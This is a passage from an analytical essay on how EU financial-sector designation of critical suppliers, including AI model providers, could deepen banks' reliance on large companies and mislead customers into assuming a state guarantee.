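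A more serious objection is that designation could draw customers to the largest suppliers and so increase the dependence the law was meant to control. A cautious bank may treat a place on the list as a recommendation, and a small provider may find it hard to compete with companies that supervisors already inspect. AI companies have shown interest in joining the EU's scheme, which suggests that they see some advantage in it. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a related worry that regulators' reliance on large companies' infrastructure and expertise could give those companies more influence over how AI rules work.

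DORA provides a partial remedy by requiring the overseer to assess whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere. A supervisor that pressed hard on this would make large suppliers easier to leave. It is unclear whether the authorities will do so for AI models, because they have not yet designated a specialist AI developer for oversight.

Designation may also mislead customers into thinking that the state guarantees the supplier. In both systems, financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, and neither government has promised to keep a designated company running. If an American order withdrew a model from European banks, the EU overseer could ask the provider for information and recommend improvements, but it could not restore the service. A bank that cancelled its own fallback because its provider had been designated would be less protected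 than before.
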